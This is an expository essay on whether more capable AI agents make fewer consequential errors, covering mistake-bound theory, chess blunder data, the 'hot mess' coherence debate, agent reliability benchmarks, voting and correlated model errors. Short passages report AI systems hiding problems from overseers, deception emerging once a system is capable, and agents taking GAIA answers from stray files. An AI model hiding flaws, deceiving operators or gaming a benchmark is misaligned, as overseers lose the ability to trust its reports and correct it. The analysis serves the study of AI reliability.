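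An agent can survive by giving up on optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's predictor with planning, may stop exploring when it no longer seems worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that might start to give 1 at some unknown time. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to one in 103, and the expected gain from further tries is less than the reward the agent would give up. An agent that stops exploring may miss something valuable, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable. juggins's agent, which fails because it keeps seeking harder problems, could fail less by leaving some of them alone.

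An agent can also ask someone who knows. Plaut and colleagues note that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful, and so allows a learner any number of mistakes as long as they become rare. Their agent has to keep the chance of catastrophe low over its whole life. In each round it either acts or asks a mentor what to do, and its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each round.

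In general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor's behaviour follows some rule from a class with a finite Littlestone dimension, an agent can learn to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking in a share of rounds that falls towards zero. This also requires that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same idea with an agent that asks for help unless its situation resembles one it has already asked about.

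A mentor would greatly help an agent building its first login system. But the agent in juggins's story is attempting physics that no human understands, so it has nobody to ask. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it offers little protection when the mentor would also have blown up the laboratory.

### Learning before the attempt that counts

Littlestone also describes a setting with a training phase, in which mistakes don't count, followed by a working phase, in which they do. An agent could make all ten of its mistakes about the alloy in the first phase and none in the second. This is the optimist's best reply to juggins. The agent may have to fail to learn, but it can fail in a simulation, learn from other people's failures on related problems, or break cheap samples before it builds anything expensive.

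Simulation works best when the simulator is exact. Go can be simulated exactly because its rules define the game completely. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. AlphaZero lost a huge number of games during that training, but the losses did no harm.

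The commenter on juggins's post who expected mistakes to "almost completely disappear" thinks that a superintelligence could do the same for the physical world. The superintelligence would fit a simulation to its data, then use it to build quicker models of larger things, from atoms to molecules, cells and eventually people. A simulation may contain millions of identical parts that share a few unknown numbers, so it takes far less data to fit than a model in which every part is different. Littlestone's bound shows how large this advantage could be. If each of 1,000 atoms has its own unknown on/off setting, there are 2 to the power 1,000 candidates and the agent might have to make 1,000 mistakes, but if all the atoms share the same ten settings, it has to make at most ten.

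The commenter adds the condition that the real world must have the same shape as the simulation. If it doesn't, the right rule is not on the list. Filmus and colleagues cover this case too. When the best candidate on the list makes k mistakes and the list has Littlestone dimension d, the expected number of mistakes for the best possible learner is

$$k+\Theta\big(\sqrt{kd}+d\big)$$

where Θ means "of the order of". Better learning can reduce the second part, but the k mistakes that come from having the wrong list remain.

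juggins's main example is a case of the wrong list. An agent that had only the data of nineteenth-century physics, juggins argues, could not have worked out quantum mechanics by thinking, however intelligent it was. The best simulation of that time would have consisted of particles obeying Newton's laws of motion and Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism. It would have reproduced planets, gases and radio waves. No choice of settings would have made it reproduce the sharp lines in the light from hydrogen, which physicists had already measured and for which Johann Balmer had published a formula in 1885.

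A sufficiently intelligent agent would at least have noticed that something was wrong, and it might also have thought of quantum mechanics as one way to put it right. Yudkowsky expects minds much smarter than ours to need much less evidence than we do, and he thinks the theoretical limits leave a lot of room for this. But juggins is probably right that a few anomalies can fit many theories and that choosing between them takes new data. The example is much weaker as an argument that such an agent would make consequential mistakes, because the data came from laboratories. When physicists in the 1920s fired electrons at crystals and found that they scattered like waves, anyone who had predicted otherwise could change their mind with no harm done.

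Experience with related problems can fail in the same way as simulation, because a good solution to one problem may not work on a slightly different one. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had. This produced a number too large for the space the software allowed for it, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

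How much an agent can rehearse also depends on the task. Lee (2024) argues in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* that engineering is easier to learn than long-term strategy because the results of a design come in quickly, while a strategy may take years to judge. Seth Herd replied that people learn strategy mostly from stories of others' successes and failures, which an AI could also read. Lee answered that these stories are a biased sample, since people pass on the surprising ones and leave out awkward details. If Lee is right, an agent might design a new engine correctly on the first attempt but still misjudge whether it should be built.

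### How often engineers succeed first time

Chip designers simulate their designs more extensively than almost anyone before sending them to the factory, because a mistake in a finished chip can mean months of delay and an expensive new round of manufacturing. The industry uses the term "first-silicon success" when the first manufactured version can go into production without another round. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of the respondents who worked on fixed-function chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024.

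The survey has some weaknesses. Siemens has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for checking chip designs. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports 320 participants working on such chips, so the 5% is at most about sixteen people, and designers of processors and AI chips were especially well represented. For years before 2024, the success rate stayed between 30% and 33%, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. But Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns that the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so some of the fall since then may come from asking different people. The 2024 and 2026 editions recruited in the same way, so the decline between them is harder to attribute to a change in participants.

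Chip designers can do nearly everything right and still have a low first-time success rate. If serious errors occur independently, the compounding formula $e^{-pN}$ gives a success rate of 5% when the average chip has three of them, and about a third when it has 1.1. Three errors are very few for a device that may contain billions of transistors.

Testing the parts separately doesn't solve the problem. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which every block is correct and the software starts up properly in emulation, but the finished product fails because of how the parts interact under real conditions. Sometimes different teams own the parts, and nobody has written down what each team assumes about the other parts. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of blocks, and a chip with 100 blocks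 has 4,950 pairs. Inexperience may also play a role. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in first-silicon success up to 2024 was especially large among companies, such as car makers, that used to buy chips and now design their own.

AI has not yet reversed the trend. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants report using AI to check designs in more than just trial projects, but only 9.0% say it is broadly integrated into their work. These are the survey's first figures on AI, so we cannot tell from them whether the teams that use it most do better.

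AI agents have also begun to design whole processors. In 2026 the start-up Verkor.io gave its system, Design Conductor, a 219-word description, and in twelve hours the system produced a complete processor core with a layout ready for manufacture. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compares this with the usual 18 to 36 months for a commercial chip, though this design was comparatively simple. The core is about as fast as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. According to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum report, the core passed its tests in simulation but had not been manufactured. The system sometimes followed debugging paths that a human engineer would have avoided, and the team estimated that a production-ready design would still need five to ten experts.

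The processor is therefore not yet an example of first-attempt success. NYU Tandon's *From “Chip Chat” to “Chip In Hand”* describes an earlier chip that was manufactured after researchers designed it in conversation with a language model. But one chip, designed with people guiding the model, can't show how often an agent working alone would succeed. To settle that, we would need to know what share of a large number of AI-designed chips worked the first time they were manufactured, and no such figure has appeared.

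New rockets have a mixed record on their first flights. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times between 2006 and 2008 before it reached orbit on the fourth attempt. The Saturn V, which later took people to the Moon, worked on its first flight in 1967, although two of its three stages had never flown before. NASA had fired all the stages on the ground first, and it had far more money and experience than SpaceX did in 2006.

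The James Webb Space Telescope shows how much money, time and testing it can take to succeed on the first attempt. Astronauts visited the Hubble telescope to correct for its misshapen mirror, but Webb was going about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where nobody could repair it. It had to unfold itself on the way, and NASA counted 344 places where a single failure could have ruined the mission. All of them worked after the launch in December 2021. By then the telescope had cost about ten billion dollars, several times the early estimates, and was more than a decade late. Webb's engineers made many mistakes, but they made them on the ground, where they could still fix them. During tests there, the sunshield tore and fasteners came loose.

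### When nobody can try again

Engineers could find Webb's faults on the ground because conditions there were similar enough to those in space. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers what happens without this advantage. Engineers usually try something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks people will probably survive advanced AI if this method works on it, so he wants researchers to concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. The method fails if the first serious error leaves nobody to correct it, or if nobody notices the error. For example, a shop can't learn from years of leaks in its customer database if it doesn't know about them. Wentworth argues that some ways of training AI make this worse, because a system rewarded for seeming to behave well may learn to hide problems from people.

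Both conditions apply to Yudkowsky's "first critical try". He thinks people would work out how to align a superintelligence within a hundred years if they could start again after every failure. To learn enough from weaker systems instead, they would have to predict every problem that will appear in the dangerous system, produce each one early in a safe system, and find solutions that still work when the system becomes far more capable. He doubts that they can do all three. For example, a system has little reason to deceive its operators until it is intelligent enough to benefit from doing so. If deception appears at a typical point, about half of the problems will appear later.

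The mistake-bound model illustrates the difficulty. Suppose two candidate rules describe how an AI will behave, and they agree in every situation in which the AI is too weak to do harm. No number of safe tests can distinguish them. The first observation that could do so comes when the AI is strong enough to do harm, and a wrong prediction would then be too dangerous to risk. More intelligence does not help a designer who has only the test results, because they are the same under either rule, but it might help one who can look inside the system and work out why it behaves as it does. Similarly, someone who understands the structure of an alloy can predict that a joint will break without first using it in a bridge.

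## How errors change as ability grows

Researchers can measure how errors change with ability only if they know which decisions were wrong. In engineering they often don't, because a flaw can stay hidden for years. They can tell in chess positions with six pieces or fewer, because computers have worked backwards from the final positions of the game to find the result of best play in each one. Researchers can use the resulting database, called a tablebase, to grade the moves that people make in these positions.

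### Chess positions with known answers

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) graded 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 moves by leading players in international tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder if it gave up a win or a draw that the player could have forced. They excluded positions the player had already lost, since no move could make those worse.

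Stronger chess players blundered less often, though the improvement levelled off at high ratings. But the danger of the position mattered more than the player's skill. Anderson and colleagues measured that danger by the share of legal moves that are blunders. Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often when 40% of the moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1800 did when 60% were. Yet a player rated 1800 should take about 97% of the points in games against one rated 1200. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

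A simple model roughly fits these results. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. If a share β of the legal moves are blunders, the chance of blundering is

$$\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

The best-fitting c is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. When half the moves are blunders, the model predicts that amateurs blunder about 6% of the time and tournament players 1%. When nine moves in ten are blunders, the figures are about 38% and 8%. Greater skill lowers the chance of a blunder at every level of danger, but no finite c brings it to zero, and players of any skill will blunder in a dangerous enough position. This is close to what juggins expects of an agent that keeps moving on to harder problems.

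Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict blunders. Half the moves in their sample were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time when given only facts about the position, 55% when given only the players' ratings, and 53% when given only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the facts about the position did not improve its accuracy. Ratings predict little about a single move but a lot about a whole game, because a small advantage on each move compounds. Ratings were also more predictive when the researchers compared moves made in the same position, where ratings alone gave 62% accuracy.

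These percentages depend on how much each factor varied in the games. If one of the players had been a tablebase, ability would have predicted errors much better, because a tablebase never blunders, even in the most dangerous of these positions. The study compares people only with other people, and a superintelligent agent might differ from a person more as a tablebase does. However, a tablebase is perfect only because somebody has already computed every answer. The tables for seven pieces exceed a hundred terabytes, and nobody can compute tables for a full board.

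The amateurs had three minutes each for the whole game, and their blunder rate rose sharply only when they had about ten seconds left. Extra time on the clock helped stronger players proportionally more than weaker ones. But players who spent longer on a move were more likely to blunder, even compared with others in the same position. Apparently, they took longer because they didn't know what to do.

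In a few of the most common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. In all the examples they show, the player could force a win and could not lose, so nobody had a reason to give up the win deliberately. Perhaps stronger players have learned a rule that works in most similar positions but fails in these. If so, they made the same sort of error as the engineers who reused Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5, and more experience of ordinary positions would make the problem worse.

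### Systematic and random error

A blunder rate does not show whether a player would make the same blunder again. Statisticians therefore split error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. When the error is the average squared distance from the right answer, the two parts add up exactly:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

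Suppose a joint in the new alloy breaks at 100 kilograms, and three agents each estimate its strength five times.

| Agent | Estimates (kg) | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 106, 108, 110, 112, 114 | 110 | 100 | 8 | 108 |
| B | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| C | 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Agent A's estimates agree fairly well with each other, but they are all too high. Asking it again will not help, just as asking another company's model does little to prevent log injection. Agent B is less accurate on a typical attempt, but its errors cancel out when its estimates are averaged. B's and C's errors are both entirely random, but C's are a hundred times smaller. You therefore can't tell how large an agent's error is from the share of it that is random.

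### The "hot mess" conjecture

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, where coherence means acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal. This is a very strong constraint on behaviour, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. If he is right, a highly intelligent agent would have trouble being practically perfect even when it knew exactly what to do. He first tested the idea with a survey in which one group of people ranked various AI models, people, animals and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the survey measured only people's opinions.

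In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, looked for the same pattern in the errors of AI models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on repairs to real software, and on questions about how an AI should behave. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. Repeating the same wrong answer counted as bias, and switching between answers counted as variance. For the software repairs, they compared which of the project's tests each attempt passed. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

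A larger share of the models' error was random on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions before answering. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but more of their error was random.

An unusually long chain of reasoning is better evidence that an agent is struggling than that thinking longer made it erratic. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one can. In that case, the link between long reasoning and erratic answers comes from the questions, not the models. When Hägele and colleagues set the models to reason for longer, accuracy rose, and the random share of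 error fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Similarly, the chess players did better when they had more time, but using a lot of it on one move was a bad sign.

The researchers sorted general-knowledge questions by difficulty, which they estimated roughly from how long the largest Qwen3 model took to answer. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and they improved fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, the share of the remaining error that was random shrank on easy questions but tended to grow on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

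The random share of error can grow even as performance improves greatly. If bias squared falls from 60 to 20 while variance falls from 40 to 30, the total error halves, but the random share rises from 40% to 60%. In their later post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues state that both parts of the error fall as models grow. In the clearest example, an artificial task, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The models learned where the program was heading sooner than they learned to follow a long path there without drifting.

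Random error is also simple to reduce by combining several attempts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a set of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the bias did not change. In the alloy example, averaging E independent estimates gives agent A an error of 100 + 8/E and agent B an error of 200/E. A's error is smaller with one estimate each, at 108 to B's 200, but with sixteen, A's error is 100.5 and B's is 12.5. The researchers note that an agent acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo a step and take it again.

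### A dispute about the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (February 2026), RobertM objected that the results on model size were, if anything, evidence against the conjecture. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the random share of error fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. RobertM added that a superhuman system with a tiny error could still score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name for what they measured.

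Sohl-Dickstein replied that the paper is about the mix of errors a model makes, not their number. He called the mix's relationship with intelligence complex and its relationship with task length "extremely robust". He argued that the mix matters because a system whose few remaining errors are random is unlikely to pursue the same wrong goal from one attempt to the next, which he thinks is a much better position to be in.

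Later that year, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, examined how the measure works on multiple-choice questions. Let $p_m$ be the share of a model's answers that match its own most common answer, and $p_g$ the share that are right. For a single question, the random share of the error is approximately

$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

If a model's most common answer is right, the score's numerator and denominator are equal and the score is 1, however rarely the model errs. To show this, Graham and colleagues ran invented answers through the original code. A model that was right eight times in nine scored 1.000, the most incoherent score possible, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times in nine scored only 0.125.

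The same problem arises with sets of questions. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each answer ten questions ten times. The weak model always gives the same wrong answer to five of the questions and is right eight times in ten on each of the other five. It departs from its usual answer 10 times and is wrong 60 times, so it scores 10/60, or about 0.17. The strong model is always right on nine questions and right eight times in ten on the last. It departs from its usual answer twice and is wrong twice, so it scores 1. The strong model is far more consistent, but its higher score means it counts as far less coherent. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the reported trend with size.

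They then applied four other measures to the original data: how often a model departs from its usual answer, how often it gets a question wrong that it usually gets right, how often two of its answers disagree, and how widely its answers spread across the options. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The same was true of the science questions.

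Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to this re-analysis, but the two sets of results are compatible. On these questions, the paper's variance is proportional to the rate at which a model departs from its usual answer, so the re-analysis confirms that random error falls as models grow. Random error's share of the total can still rise if systematic error falls faster, as it did for the strong model in the example. A score of 1.000 for a model that is right eight times in nine is a poor description of its coherence, but it correctly indicates that a majority vote over enough attempts would remove its errors.

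The re-analysis also casts less doubt on the long-reasoning result. The fault that Graham and colleagues found tends to raise a model's score when the model is more accurate. But the models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and their scores on those questions were still higher.

Graham and colleagues also ran their own test, using 175 short questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers, counting two positions as different only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. The 16 standard models, including Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. But every model contradicted itself at least once on some questions, with the share ranging from 6% to 29% across models. The researchers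 chose questions that should be easy to answer consistently, so the low average is weak evidence of how consistent the models would be on difficult work.

Further training on a narrow subject made one of these models, GPT-4.1, much less consistent. When the researchers asked the original 20 times who it was, it gave the same account each time. A version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts, and it had also become worse at school mathematics. Another version was as good at mathematics as the original but contradicted itself more. Consistency therefore depends on training as well as ability, and an agent could lose it without scoring lower on tests. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in some of these versions.

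### Accuracy and reliability

Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from building a login system. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on longer tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The researchers also used 26 tasks from τ-bench in which an agent handles requests from airline customers, leaving out 24 others because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

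Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, simulated faults in the agent's tools and, after the agent finished, asked how confident it was. They combined most of the results into a reliability score between 0 and 1, but reported safety separately so that averaging would not obscure rare disasters.

A customer can't judge from accuracy alone how reliably an agent will do a given task. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task will complete all five of five attempts at a given task only about a third of the time. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest has the same accuracy, but it completes all five attempts on 80% of tasks, and the customer can find out which ones with a trial run.

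The researchers concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The agents coped well with faults in their tools, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. The newest models broke the rules of τ-bench less often than older ones, but their most common violation was still getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund.

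The project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the scores. The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which their makers have since replaced. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. While preparing the final results, the team found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers from a stray file or other websites, and blocked access to these sources.

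The gains in reliability look small partly because reliability starts much closer to perfect than accuracy does. The lowest-ranked agent on the Princeton list has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, and the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. The better agent is therefore about 70% closer to perfect accuracy and 58% closer to perfect reliability. About three-quarters of the improvement in reliability comes from better estimates of confidence, and much less comes from consistency.

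The consistency scores are also hard to compare between strong and weak agents. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. But five failures also score 1, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The lowest-ranked agent scores 0.80, well above the 0.69 of an agent that gets two-thirds of its tasks right. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Part of the reason may be that smaller models fail the same tasks every time. As an agent improves, it probably passes through a stage where it can do many tasks, but not yet dependably.

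An unreliable agent is less dangerous if it can tell when it has failed. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims to be 80% sure. Recent models have become noticeably better calibrated, but they have not consistently improved at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones. The most accurate agent on the Princeton list, which is 80.0% accurate, rates a success above a failure only about 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

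The study covers only two benchmarks, one of them very small, and connects the models to their tools in only one way on each. A different setup might make the same models more dependable, as better tools did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini when it wrote secure code.

### Frequency, kind and predictability

All three AI studies fit the prediction that a more capable agent errs less often, and none found a level of ability at which errors stop. The evidence about the kind of error is weaker, because it comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. It suggests that greater ability reduces both systematic and random error, and that random error may shrink more slowly on hard questions. That would be fairly good news for the optimist, since repeated attempts can remove random errors. But the studies measured bias by comparing the models' output with existing answers and tests, so they could not detect errors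 that the models shared with the people who wrote those answers and tests.

Agents have become better at estimating how often they fail, but not consistently better at telling which of their attempts have failed. Suppose the shop's agent builds ten login systems and leaves a security hole in one of them. A well-calibrated agent could correctly report that each system has a 90% chance of being safe, but the shop needs to know which one has the hole. If the hole came from a random error, a second attempt would probably not contain it, and comparing the two versions might expose it. But if the agent misunderstands how attackers use password reset links, the second attempt will contain the same hole, and the comparison won't reveal it.

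## Catching errors by repetition and checking

Irving's prediction that an AI could be "essentially immune to bad errors" depends on how much repetition and checking can reduce an agent's errors. In *Increasingly bizarre typos?* he argues that an agent can use them to get as close to perfection as it likes, because engineers already know how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

### How voting makes errors rare

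Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If three copies of the agent answer independently and the majority wins, the result is wrong only when at least two copies err. The chance of that is $3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3$, or 2.8%. With five copies it is 0.86%, and with seven it is 0.27%. Each extra pair of copies divides the error rate by about three. A vote among 21 copies would be wrong about once in 740,000 questions.

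Something has to count the votes, and that part can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann dealt with this problem in lectures he gave in 1952. His design carries each signal on a bundle of wires instead of a single wire. Voting parts read the wires in groups of three and pass on the majority's signal, and the design shuffles the wires between rounds so that errors don't bunch together. If a share x of the wires carry the wrong signal and each voting part errs with probability ε, the share after one round is

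$$x'=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3x^2-2x^3)$$

If the voting parts err 1% of the time, the share of wrong wires in a bundle falls from 10% to 3.7% after one round and 1.4% after two, then settles just above 1%. Individual wires keep failing, but the chance that most of the bundle is wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of wires. If the voting parts err 20% of the time, they add more errors than they remove. The share of wrong wires rises from 10% to 22%, then 27%, and approaches one half, where the bundle carries no information. The threshold between these outcomes is an error rate of one in six.

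Other designs have different thresholds, but in each case, once the parts are better than the threshold, an engineer can make the whole machine as reliable as she wants. A bigger machine needs thicker bundles, but their thickness grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts. Irving notes that Ben-Or and Aharonov proved a similar theorem for quantum computers.

Irving then applies this to thought. People correct their own errors too, but unevenly, and in many areas too weakly to reach the threshold. An AI that designs itself could add correction wherever it was lacking, but Irving doesn't think it would want as much as possible everywhere. With too many errors, a long train of thought turns into noise after a few steps, and with too few, a promising idea may die out before the AI has explored it. He therefore expects the best error rate for creative thought to be close to the threshold,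 so that the AI needs only a little more work to cross it. It can replay an important thought, turn it into explicit steps and check those until practically no errors remain, much as a mathematician turns a conjecture into a proof. Irving says people can do this too but don't do it enough.

The theorems cover parts whose correct output is well defined and that fail independently. For example, a wire should carry either a 0 or a 1, and one wire's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Irving's argument applies to an agent's decisions only as far as they have well-defined correct answers and their errors are independent.

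### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) study a task that closely resembles it. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

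Meyerson and colleagues used fresh copies of a language model for each move. Each copy received a strategy for solving the puzzle, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and had to produce the next move and the resulting positions. The system ran new copies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

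Suppose each copy is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer. The chance that the right answer is the first to get k votes ahead is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each copy errs once in a thousand moves, which is about the measured rate for short answers, a system without voting would make about a thousand errors on average in a run of about a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. A lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s.

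The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap model that does not reason at length before answering. Each move took at least three answers, so the run needed more than three million. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that more advanced reasoning models would have cost more even if they had never erred, because each answer costs more. An agent may therefore reach a very low error rate more cheaply by organising weak copies well than by becoming more intelligent.

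However, the puzzle suits voting unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no copy had to work out what to do. Each move had one right answer, so the system could count votes by looking for identical answers. That method would not work for a login system, because two secure versions might not share a single line of code. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge which answers are equivalent, but that model would also make errors.

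Voting also works much better on small steps than on whole designs. If an agent gets 99% of moves right and the copies vote on 100 moves at a time, only 37% of their answers will be free of errors. If they vote on 1,000 moves at a time, only about one answer in 23,000 will be, and the system uses computation on all the failed ones. Someone therefore has to split the problem into small steps first. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents vote on the splitting too, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but they leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way. Chip engineers routinely split a design into blocks, and many of the remaining errors come from what each team wrongly assumed about the others' blocks.

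The copies did not always fail independently, even on this puzzle. When the researchers tried 10,000 random moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, and a few others had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason. If the system had accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two answers would both have been wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected by chance. Discarding those answers helped mainly by removing some of these shared errors.

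### When copies fail together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several copies or checkers fail together because they share a flaw. Suppose every copy of an agent gives the same wrong answer in one case in 100. In the other 99, each copy errs independently 10% of the time.

| Copies voting | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if all copies also fail together in 1% of cases |
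|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 1.3% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

No number of copies can bring the error rate below 1%. With five copies, shared failures already cause more than half of the errors, so an agent that wants to improve further should look for the shared flaw instead of adding copies.

Copies can also fail together just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose an agent is wrong 60% of the time on a tenth of its yes-or-no questions and 4.4% of the time on the rest, or about 10% overall. A vote among a great many copies will get almost every easy question right and almost every hard one wrong, so the error rate will still be about 10%. The vote makes the agent more consistent but no more accurate, for the same reason that Hägele and colleagues could average away o4-mini's variance but not its bias.

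Using different designers helps less than one might hope. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million test cases. Individually, the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced. Some inputs were difficult, and programmers working separately made mistakes on the same ones. A vote among several programs was still more reliable than a typical single program, but the improvement was much smaller than it would have been if the errors were independent.

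Language models share errors as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. In a second comparison, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more. More accurate models also tended to agree more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

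Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models often agree even if they err independently. Two such models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured only the agreement beyond what independent errors would produce. This excess agreement rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

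Faulty answer keys may explain some of the similarity in models' errors. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. As models improve, these questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors, so the models seem to err more alike. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old.

Even if the trend is real, better models may still make fewer errors in common. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and share half of those errors, so both are wrong on 10%. If two better models are each wrong on only 5% and share four-fifths of their errors, both are wrong on 4%. A second opinion adds less in the better pair, though, because each model can catch only a fifth of the other's errors, compared with half in the first pair.

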